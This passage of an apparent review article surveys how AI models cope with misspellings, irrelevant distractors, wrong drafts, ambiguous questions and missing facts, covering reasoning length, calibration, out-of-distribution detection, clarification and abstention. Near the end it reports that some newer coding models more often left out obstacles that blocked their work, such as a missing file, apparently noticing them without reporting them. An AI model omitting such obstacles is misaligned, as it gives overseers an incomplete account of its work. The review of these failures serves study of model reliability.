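Different models had trouble with different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between one model's changes and another's was zero on average, and questions that other models had marked as ambiguous were no more likely to be affected. This makes it hard to attribute the losses to the questions themselves, because if some were simply confusing, several models should have had trouble with the same ones. The missing-information view can't explain the losses either, since the extra text removed nothing from the questions.

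Invented words are also easy for a model to ignore. Zhang and colleagues found the largest average changes when the extra text was a series of other questions with their answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that accuracy falls further the more the distractors resemble the question. A small change after 10,000 tokens of nonsense therefore doesn't show that a model will cope with a page of plausible but irrelevant facts.

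### What training changes

Language models tolerate strange spellings better as training goes on, as we would expect if narrow training data caused these weaknesses. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. Typing errors and unusual ways of splitting words into tokens both disturbed the model's internal numbers less as training went on, except in the last layer. The model had only seen text split in the standard way, so it had learned something more general than those examples. Misspellings are common on the web and may have taught it to read words in pieces.

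Zheng and colleagues found that models that had completed only the first stage of training often understood oddly split text but imitated its apparent mistakes and wrote nonsense. Training on instructions and replies largely fixed this by teaching the models to answer a prompt rather than continue it in the same style.

The same stage can make distractors more harmful. After such training, Gemma 4 12B answered many more questions correctly, but Zhang and colleagues found that its loss on the worst-affected tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Qwen3.5-9B changed in the same direction. So more training doesn't always make a model more robust, and what the training covers matters.

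The shortcut view plausibly explains the distractor results. In most text, the sentences just before a question are related to it, so a model will usually do better if they always influence its answer. An unrelated sentence about computers breaks that pattern. Kukreja and colleagues did not study how the heads acquired their behaviour, so this remains a guess. None of these experiments tested people on the same prompts, so they can't show how much the distractors would also worsen people's answers.

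Some developers now address misspelling by adding examples of it to the training data. The makers of *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, started with prompts by native speakers that included missing dots, words run together and dialect mixed into formal Arabic. They then used another model to produce thousands of variations for training. They also added 10,000 prompts, in English and Arabic, with misspellings that have more than one plausible correction. For those, the model is supposed to ask what the user meant if a wrong guess could mislead.

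## Does longer reasoning protect a model from noise?

Longer reasoning clearly helps a language model combine many pieces of noisy evidence. But it does not reliably protect the model from material it should ignore, and in some tests reasoning models lost more accuracy to such material than similar models that answered directly. Reasoning may also make typing errors more harmful. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to them when it reasoned before answering.

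Reasoning can't add information to the input, so it can only help a model use more of what is there.

### Finding the biased button

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three 50 per cent of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, then has to name the biased button. The game hides up to three buttons in each round, so the player can't always press the one they want.

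At the start, each button has a 25 per cent chance of being the biased one. If button A shows red, the new probability is

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5 per cent

Using odds makes it easier to keep track. Red is 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from an ordinary one, so each red multiplies the odds by 1.8. Green is a fifth as likely, so each green multiplies them by 0.2.

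| Results from button A | Odds that A is the biased button | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Red | 1.8 to 3 | 37.5% |
| Red, red | 3.24 to 3 | 51.9% |
| Red, red, green | 0.65 to 3 | 17.8% |

One green outweighs two reds. After the green, each of the other buttons has a 27 per cent chance, so a player who sticks with A because it was ahead earlier is making a mistake.

Even with perfect play, the ideal observer names the right button in only 67.8 per cent of games, averaged over all lengths. Forty-six people played 100 games each and named the right button in about 61 per cent, about the same as the best language model.

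### Weighing evidence and collecting it

A player can lose accuracy by pressing the wrong buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal observer would have named the right button from each player's results. Any shortfall in that figure from 67.8 per cent is due to poor presses, and the remaining gap between it and the player's own accuracy is due to poor weighing of the evidence.

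| | Lost through poor presses | Lost through poor weighing | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0 | 0 | 67.8% |
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | 60.5% |
| Models with extended reasoning, average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | 59.8% |

People and reasoning models therefore reach similar scores but make different mistakes. Raising the reasoning effort of eight models cut their losses from poor weighing by an average of 10.9 points, but cut their losses from poor presses by only 3.0.

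Models also benefited more from longer games when they could use extended reasoning. Their success rate was 40 points higher after 15 presses than after 2, compared with a gain of only about 3 points for models that had to answer with a single token.

In one game, for example, the evidence stopped favouring button C and began to favour A around the eleventh press. The open model gpt-oss-20b switched to A when it reasoned at length, but stayed with C when it reasoned briefly. A statistical model fitted to all the games suggests that weaker players often gave too much weight to either early or late results, and that extended reasoning made the weighting more even.

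Too little reasoning doesn't seem to explain why models chose poorly when pressing buttons. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length, it wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens while choosing what to press and only 2,000 to 5,000 while making its final choice. The best press in this game is the available button most likely to be the biased one. Models usually named that button at the end, but during the game they pressed it less often than people did.

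The comparison with people is imperfect because they played a graphical version in a live competition, while the models read text. The graphical version also stopped people from choosing hidden buttons, which models sometimes did, but leaving out games with these invalid presses hardly changed the effect of reasoning. Outside a game, a model might gather information by taking a second photograph or asking the user a question. Longer reasoning may improve its choice of these actions much less than its use of the results.

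### From school arithmetic to an economics exam

Every result in the button game is relevant. Distractors pose a different problem, because the right response is to ignore them.

Suppose a word problem says that a baker sold 48 loaves at 2 dollars each and that five of them were smaller than usual. The baker still earned 96 dollars, but a model may subtract the five loaves. GSM-NoOp, a test from 2024, added one such irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, cites accuracy losses of up to 65 per cent on this test. The models tested are more than two years old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

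Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors in a test called GSM-DC. They generated each problem from a map of which quantities depend on which, so they could add distractors that had no bearing on the answer. On problems that needed five steps, raising the number of distractors from 1 to 15 cut the share of solutions with every step correct from 43 to 19 per cent for Grok-3-Beta and from 26 to 2 per cent for GPT-4.1. The share of correct final answers fell less. Writing out their steps in a set format was not enough to protect the models.

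Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more harm when a problem needs more steps. That seems plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain, because the growth rate they give for Grok's errors on five-step problems would take its error rate well above 100 per cent at 15 distractors.

Akimitsu's own test is harder and more recent. It has 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of every problem with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, and gave both versions to 38 models five times, with and without asking for an explanation. The passage lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

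| Type of model | Number | Original problem | With irrelevant passage | Loss in points | Loss as a share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the differences in percentage points could be due to chance. The conclusion depends partly on the measure. As a share of original accuracy, the models that reason by default lost only slightly more than half as much as those with no reasoning mode. But their errors rose by 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the others. The safest reading is that the test found no protection in percentage points but doesn't rule out a modest amount. The test also compares different models, so it doesn't show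 how longer reasoning would affect any one model.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy on both versions of the problems but did not measurably reduce the harm from the passage. The passage lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58 to 46 per cent, but graders judged that the answer followed from the written reasoning about as often with the passage (85 per cent) as without it (86 per cent). A reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the reasoning would therefore miss most of these errors.

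The models did not seem to detect that the passage made the problems harder. When asked to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, they rated the versions with the passage about 0.2 points easier on average, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The passage reduced accuracy most, by 17.6 points, on the problems each model had rated easiest, and least, by 6.1 points, on those it had rated hardest. Part of that contrast arises because models had never solved 42 per cent of the hardest group even without the passage, so accuracy on those problems could not fall.

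Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means that few outsiders can check that the added passages are irrelevant.

### Text that looks like evidence

An unrelated passage is easier to dismiss than one that looks like relevant evidence. *Lost in the Noise* compares the two using NoisyBench, a collection of 11 tests. Each question comes in four versions: on its own, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with misleading material that a language model wrote to look relevant. The researchers removed any added text that helped with the answer. The table shows some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025.

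| | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME25) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Combining facts from several documents (Musique) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Retail tasks with software tools (TauBench) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

The look-alike material hardly affected performance on competition mathematics, where the problem contains everything the model needs. It did the most harm in tasks where the model had to take facts or instructions from the surrounding text. A single average is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will perform on a particular task.

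The size of the loss also depends on how scores are averaged. NoisyBench uses the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores extra weight. The study's headline loss of about 80 per cent comes from a small model whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3, largely because it scored 0.8 on one test. The ordinary average of the same scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45 per cent.

Giving models a document search tool and a calculator made them less robust to noise. They did better on clean questions than they did without tools, but worse on all three noisy versions. The researchers suggest that these agents relied on whatever the tools returned. An early misreading could also lead the next search to return more irrelevant text.

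Models reasoned for longer and got fewer answers right when the added text was more similar to the question. *Lost in the Noise* treats this as evidence that extra reasoning does harm. But a confusing passage could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, in which case cutting the reasoning short might make things worse. Akimitsu's irrelevant passages lowered accuracy without making the models reason for longer, which suggests that longer reasoning and lower accuracy don't always occur together.

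*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested the effect of reasoning length more directly. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed highly accurate as their reasoning grew longer. The researchers had to build special tasks to find cases where longer reasoning lowered accuracy. In one kind, a problem might mention a cat and a dog and add an irrelevant probability about their weights. *Lost in the Noise* gave these problems to a small reasoning model and found that the model's attention to the added sentence was much higher when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

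### Rewarding a model for finding the useful part

The NoisyBench researchers tried several remedies. Better prompts rarely helped, and neither did methods that rewrote or reorganized the surrounding text, partly because the same distractors misled the language model doing the rewriting. Training models to imitate good answers to noisy questions usually made them worse, apparently because they lost some of their earlier skills.

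Reinforcement learning worked better. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers, and whatever led to a reward is strengthened. Rewarding only right final answers also rewards a model that was misled along the way and guessed correctly. The researchers therefore added a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful part of the input in a marked section of its reasoning, and it gets this reward only if a second model finds that the section matches the text that was actually helpful.

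| Average score with look-alike material | Before training | Imitating good answers | Reward for right answers | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Adding RARE raised each score by about 2 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The correct-answer reward accounted for most of the improvement in the two smaller models, while the largest model gained little from either reward.

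Some of the gain probably comes from general improvement rather than resistance to distractors. After training with both rewards, the DeepSeek model scored 38.1 on hard science questions with look-alike distractors, higher than the 30.0 it scored before training on the same questions without distractors.

Yang and colleagues also found that training on distractors helped. Models trained on problems with many irrelevant statements did better on new problems, including ones that needed more steps than any in the training set. Both results fit the coverage view.

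### A wrong first attempt

Developers often ask a model to review an earlier attempt and improve it. A wrong attempt is a particularly persuasive distractor. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the results on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

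| | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

Across four sets of competition problems, most open models lost about 10 to 20 points, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 never lost more than about 6 points because of one wrong draft. The sets contained only 10 to 21 problems each, so small differences between models mean little.

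Even when told that the draft was wrong, the models were still substantially less accurate on every type of task except a test of general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues investigated why with a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution has a definite structure, so a program can count the changes needed to turn one into another. The models' solutions were structurally closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not. They seem to have reused parts of its method even while looking for a new answer.

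When the two Nemotron models correctly rejected the flawed draft, they recovered most or all of their normal accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than normal after correctly rejecting it.

Repeated revision made GPT-OSS-20B steadily less accurate. Having it instead solve each problem several times from scratch and taking the most common answer raised accuracy. Separate attempts can average out errors, as independent observations of a noisy signal do, but each revision depends on the draft before it.

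The available remedies only partly work. GPT-OSS-20B's score in the table rose from 20.5 to 45.8 per cent when it first planned its own approach and then kept only the useful steps from the draft, but such filtering at least doubles the computation. Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to start afresh whenever it found a mistake. This raised its accuracy from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent on one set of competition problems, but only from 18.8 to 20.7 per cent on another. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

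### Irrelevant details in a picture

The clearest comparison between noise and distractors comes from images. For *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) edited 506 pictures from existing tests, most of which asked for reasoning about mathematics, charts or diagrams. Each edit added a true but irrelevant detail without changing the right answer, and people checked every picture. The researchers also tested the models on pictures with ordinary damage such as blur and static.

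Researchers compared each reasoning model with the model it was built from, so both had the same basic design.

| | Original picture | With irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| MMR1, a reasoning version | 83.4% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLThinker, a reasoning version | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% |

The five reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points on the edited pictures, while the original lost 6.3. MMR1, one of the reasoning versions, still scored highest of the family on those pictures because it started from a higher score. Its final score would matter to someone choosing a model, even though MMR1 was less robust by the usual measures.

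With blur, static and similar damage, the reasoning models kept about as many of their correct answers on the same 506 pictures as the original models did. With irrelevant details, they kept about 6 points fewer. The extra training therefore seems to have left the models' vision much as it was but made them more likely to use irrelevant details.

The written answers support this explanation. GPT-5, which lost 3.6 points overall, mentioned the added detail in 53 per cent of its wrong answers on the edited pictures and in 9 per cent of its right ones. These mentions don't prove that the detail caused the mistakes, because a model can mention a detail to dismiss it.

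### Distractors that reasoning models resist

Other experiments favour reasoning models. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) had models choose the best of several answers after adding an irrelevant sentence to one of them, such as a statement that Answer A would go hiking at the weekend. On the human-preference dataset that gave DeepSeek-R1 the most trouble, adding a sentence to the better answer cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 68 to 56 per cent. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the reasoning training, fell from 70 to 40 per cent.

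On factual questions in four subjects, R1's accuracy never changed by more than 4 points, while V3's changed by up to 8. A smaller reasoning model's accuracy changed by up to 9 points, though most of the changes were improvements. R1 answered at least 95 per cent of the original mathematics and chemistry questions correctly, which suggests it had little need to rely on hints in the wording.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found large differences among reasoning models. Each problem required four steps of deduction from a list of rules, to which the researchers added increasing numbers of irrelevant rules. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and GPT-OSS-20B still solved every problem with 128 irrelevant rules, while DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65 per cent with only 64. Some models without special reasoning training also remained highly reliable.

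GPT-OSS-20B made no mistakes when given 128 irrelevant rules, but it lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy when a mathematics problem came with a single wrong draft. The model could ignore the other rules once it had found the four it needed, whereas the draft contained a complete, plausible solution. Whether the extra text contains such a solution probably matters more than how long it is.

More recent models still have this problem to some extent. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) added misleading turns to long conversations about science with models including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These turns included confusions of correlation with causation and appeals to authority that put pressure on the model. Performance fell a lot in some conditions and only a little in others.

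Unlike the button game, these distractor tests report no matched human groups, so they can't show whether people would do better. Psychologists have found related weaknesses in people. In the flanker task, which Yang and colleagues cite, people respond more slowly and less accurately when there are more distractors. Cheng and colleagues point to anchoring, in which a figure or suggestion continues to influence people's judgement after they learn that it is wrong. The evidence for the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken people's predictions, is now doubtful. These findings don't measure how many points graduate students would lose to the irrelevant passages in Akimitsu's exam. The simplest way to measure that would be to give graduate students the exam.

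## Can a system tell when its input is too poor or too ambiguous to answer?

AI systems can sometimes tell, but not reliably. Many models produce an internal signal that separates their right answers from their wrong ones when damage to the input is mild. The signal tends to fail when the damage is severe, and it doesn't show whether a question is ambiguous or the model lacks the answer. Language models also rarely act on the problems they can identify. They usually answer when it would be better to decline or ask for more information.

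### When abstaining costs less than answering

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow published a rule for deciding when a classifier should abstain. Let an error cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − c

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining a penalty of 0.2, a model should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. A model that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right only 60 per cent of the time will answer anyway, and its average penalty will be 0.4, twice that of abstaining.

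Chow's rule works best when confidence varies with the difficulty of the input. Suppose three classifiers give identical answers to 1,000 photographs. They are right on 98 per cent of the 500 clear ones and 50 per cent of the 500 foggy ones, but they report different levels of confidence.

| Reported confidence | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% if clear, 50% if foggy | 10 | 500 | 110 |
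| 74% for every photograph | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 90% for every photograph | 260 | 0 | 260 |

The classifier in the middle row is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy of 74 per cent, yet it abstains on everything and incurs nearly twice the penalty of the first. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50 per cent for a useless signal and 100 per cent for a perfect one.

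### Confidence tuned on clean inputs

Developers often correct a classifier's confidence after training, using a method called temperature scaling. With two possible labels,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is the gap between the two labels' scores and T is a number fitted to labelled examples. A gap of 3 gives 95 per cent confidence without correction (T = 1) and 88 per cent with T = 1.5. The correction is right if the classifier gets 88 per cent of such clean photographs right. In fog, accuracy at the same gap might be 60 per cent, but the confidence would still be 88, because T depends only on the photographs used to fit it.

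In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration on pictures with 16 kinds of damage at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean and mildly damaged pictures, but calibration error grew considerably as the damage increased. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better, and five networks provided most of the benefit. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits received images that weren't digits, and most methods still gave high confidence.

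*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models with three older ones and found that the newer models were underconfident on clean photographs. On the re-collected ImageNet photographs, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

This improvement came from accuracy falling by more than confidence did, which offset some of the newer models' underconfidence. It doesn't show that the models can detect a harder input. The benefit is lost if the underconfidence is corrected in advance. For one of the newer models, EVA, correction by temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction at the two highest grades of image damage, by 1.8 and 3.4 points.

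A developer can't safely choose a model by its calibration on clean inputs. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 satellite-image models by calibration, first on clean images and then under grade 3 cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Accuracy rankings were more stable under cloud, with a correlation of 0.39, but sensor noise scrambled them too.

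The probability that a model assigns to its own words is often a better guide to whether its answer is right than its stated confidence. In the food-photograph test by Ferdous, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence was nearly useless, but the probability of its answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 90 per cent in most conditions. However, the model was usually right, so those scores are based on very few mistakes.

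In severe darkness, accuracy collapsed and the internal signal also failed. The signal fell by less than 6 points, and its AUROC dropped to 62 per cent, which could be due to chance. Temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 65 to 76 per cent. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model receives the image, and Tesla's warning about poor visibility follows the same general idea. Such a check can detect darkness or blur, but it would not flag a sharp photograph of an unknown species.

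### Detecting an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a familiarity score and rejects those that score too low. The simplest detectors use the classifier's highest share as the score, assuming that the classifier will split the shares among several species when an animal is unfamiliar. Others measure how far the numbers that represent a photograph lie from the average for each known species. Researchers evaluate the detector by its AUROC, which in this case is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one.

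No detector can recognize every kind of unfamiliar input well. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may look alike, no detector trained only on familiar ones will approach the best possible performance on every kind of unfamiliar input, however large its training set grows. An earlier version of the proof appeared in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (NeurIPS 2022).

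Suppose a detector learns to recognize horses and zebras from photographs, then receives a grey, horse-like shape in fog. In one reserve the only other animals are giraffes, so the detector should accept the shape as a horse. Another reserve has many donkeys, which the detector hasn't learned to recognize, so it should reject the shape. The training photographs are the same for both reserves, so the detector is the same too, and it has to do worse than the best possible detector in at least one of them, even if it learns from more photographs of horses and zebras.

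Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a detector can't always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues proved that, with standard fully connected networks, it can do so only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but so many are possible that the guarantee is probably of little practical use.

Detection can still be learnable if developers can assume something about the unfamiliar inputs, for example that the images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. For a wildlife classifier, X-rays could meet that condition but an unlisted species of antelope could not. The proof also applies to detectors trained without unfamiliar examples. A developer who collects photographs of donkeys can train a detector to reject donkeys, but its success with them is little evidence that it will reject other unlisted species.

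### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

A question can lack a single right answer even when everything in it is familiar. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the film, and a helpful assistant would ask which one the user meant.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models labelled roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones correctly. But when given the questions to answer, they asked for clarification on at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

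The gap is large, but the first figure overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100 per cent on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and recognized only 15 to 27 per cent of the ambiguous questions. The second figure may understate how readily the models ask for clarification, because the test prompt included an instruction to answer directly.

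Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46 to 55 per cent but made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that a question is answerable. A passage about the 1982 film would supply a name but wouldn't show which film the user meant.

### When several answers are right

If a model won't ask unprompted, a separate program could look for signs of uncertainty and ask on its behalf. One common method puts the same question to the model several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread:

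entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Entropy is 0 if every answer agrees and rises as they scatter.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the spread of a model's answers indicates its error when only one answer is right. They measure error by how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, which in this case is −ln of the probability it gives the right answer. If the model's answers scatter widely, none of them can have a high probability, including the right one, so the error must be large. If they agree, the error is probably small, provided the model is generally accurate.

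The link no longer holds when several answers are right. A model that gives one answer 67 per cent of the time and another 33 per cent has an entropy of 0.63.

| What is true | Model's error |
|---|---|
| Both answers are right, in the same 67–33 proportions | 0 |
| Only the first answer is right | 0.40 |
| Only the second answer is right | 1.11 |

The scatter is identical in all three rows. For any number of possible answers, K, no formula that uses only the model's probabilities can determine the model's error. The true proportions might match the model's exactly, making the error zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, at most 1/K, making the error at least ln K.

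Tomov and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the results agreed with the theory. They measured how often entropy correctly ranked two questions by the model's error. It did so 73 to 91 per cent of the time when each question had one right answer. On two collections of questions with several right answers, the ranges fell to 52 to 59 per cent and 57 to 67 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Ranking questions by the disagreement between three different models was no more accurate.

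The test sets a demanding standard. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true proportions from how often each answer appears in Wikipedia. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, the proportions are 67 per cent Elsa and 33 per cent Anna. A model that always answered "Elsa" would be right every time and would satisfy a user who wanted one correct name, but its error by this measure would be infinite because it gives Anna no probability.

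These questions also differ from the one about Annie, because they would still have more than one right answer after any clarification. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with a crucial detail removed. They then scored 16 uncertainty measures on how well each picked out bad responses to reject, with 1 for perfect selection and 0 for random.

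Every measure did worse when it had to detect more than gaps in the model's knowledge. The best one scored 0.64 on questions with a single right answer, 0.39 on those with several, and 0.43 on a mixture of clear and incomplete questions. Goloburda and colleagues report that questions with several right answers and incomplete questions cause opposite failures. A model looks uncertain when there are several right answers, even though any of them would do, but it can answer an incomplete question with too much confidence.

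Even when a question is clear, a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods for estimating uncertainty measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, so they miss errors that it repeats every time.

### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A system needs to distinguish ambiguous input from a gap in its own knowledge to decide whether to ask the user or look something up. Two groups tried to separate these cases in 2026.

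*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure a question's ambiguity from its possible meanings rather than its answers. For "When did the series The Office end?", a language model writes more precise versions, such as one about the British series and one about the American. It then groups versions that mean the same thing and can estimate how likely each meaning is. The ambiguity score is the entropy of those meanings. Two equally likely meanings give a score of 0.69, while a 95–5 split gives 0.20.

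Leaving out the answers avoids two mistakes. A model that has information about only one of the series might give that series' end date for both, which would hide the ambiguity. If it has information about neither, it might guess different dates for two wordings of the same question, making the question look ambiguous when it isn't.

Averaged over three test sets, the method separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 63.3 per cent, compared with 60.9 for the best earlier method that used answers. It also produced 4 to 26 times less text, and in most comparisons its scores were less closely tied to the model's ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. But given one ambiguous and one clear question, it would still rank them in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

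Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, start from what the particular model knows. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Their method, CircleClar, has three steps:

1. The model lists every plausible answer, several times over.
2. For each answer, it writes a precise question that should lead to that answer, such as one that names the 1967 film.
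3. It answers each precise question several times, and the program keeps the original answer only if the model returns to it reliably.

If no answers remain, the system abstains. If one remains, it gives that answer. If two or more remain, it asks the user which meaning they intended.

In most of the tests, CircleClar chose between answering, asking and abstaining better than telling the model to choose did. It was also the best method for recovering the model's set of right answers in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage was smaller for larger models. On one set of database questions, CircleClar scored 48.6, while asking GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers scored 52.0.

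Tang and colleagues make the debatable choice to count "Scarlett Johansson" as the right response if a model has information on only the 2016 film, because it has no alternative to offer. A user who meant the 1967 film would get a wrong answer without warning. The model could have responded "Which film?" without information on both casts, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out meanings a model can identify but can't give an answer for.

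### Missing facts and reasoning training

Some questions cannot be answered because a necessary fact is missing. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much medicine to give at the prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out a fact needed to answer them, and others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training or have no known answer. The 20 models tested abstained almost every time on one set of unknowable questions and almost never on one set of medical questions. On average, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as one with 8 billion.

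Reasoning training made two models worse at declining to answer. On average, they abstained correctly 24 per cent less often than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics problems from which researchers had deleted necessary facts, and they often invented those facts. Longer reasoning, up to about 4,000 tokens, improved accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention unchanged or worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

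The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, instructions describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in needless abstention. This suggests that the models' default behavior causes part of the failure.

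These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and only two pairs isolate the effect of reasoning training, so the size of the effect may be different now. But the problem hasn't disappeared. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A missing file is usually much easier to detect than a vague question, so the models probably noticed the obstacles but didn't report them.

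### Rewards for asking, and needless questions

Chow's rule suggests why training might discourage abstention. If a model scores 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer. This sets c to 1 and the confidence threshold to zero, so the model should always guess. Deducting 4 points for a wrong answer would raise the threshold to 80 per cent, where the expected gain of 0.8 points equals the expected loss of 0.2 × 4.

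Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards of this kind explain their results. They followed one open model, Tülu 3, through its training and found that abstention got worse in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Su and Cardie make a similar argument about human raters, who may reward a helpful-looking answer more than a question.

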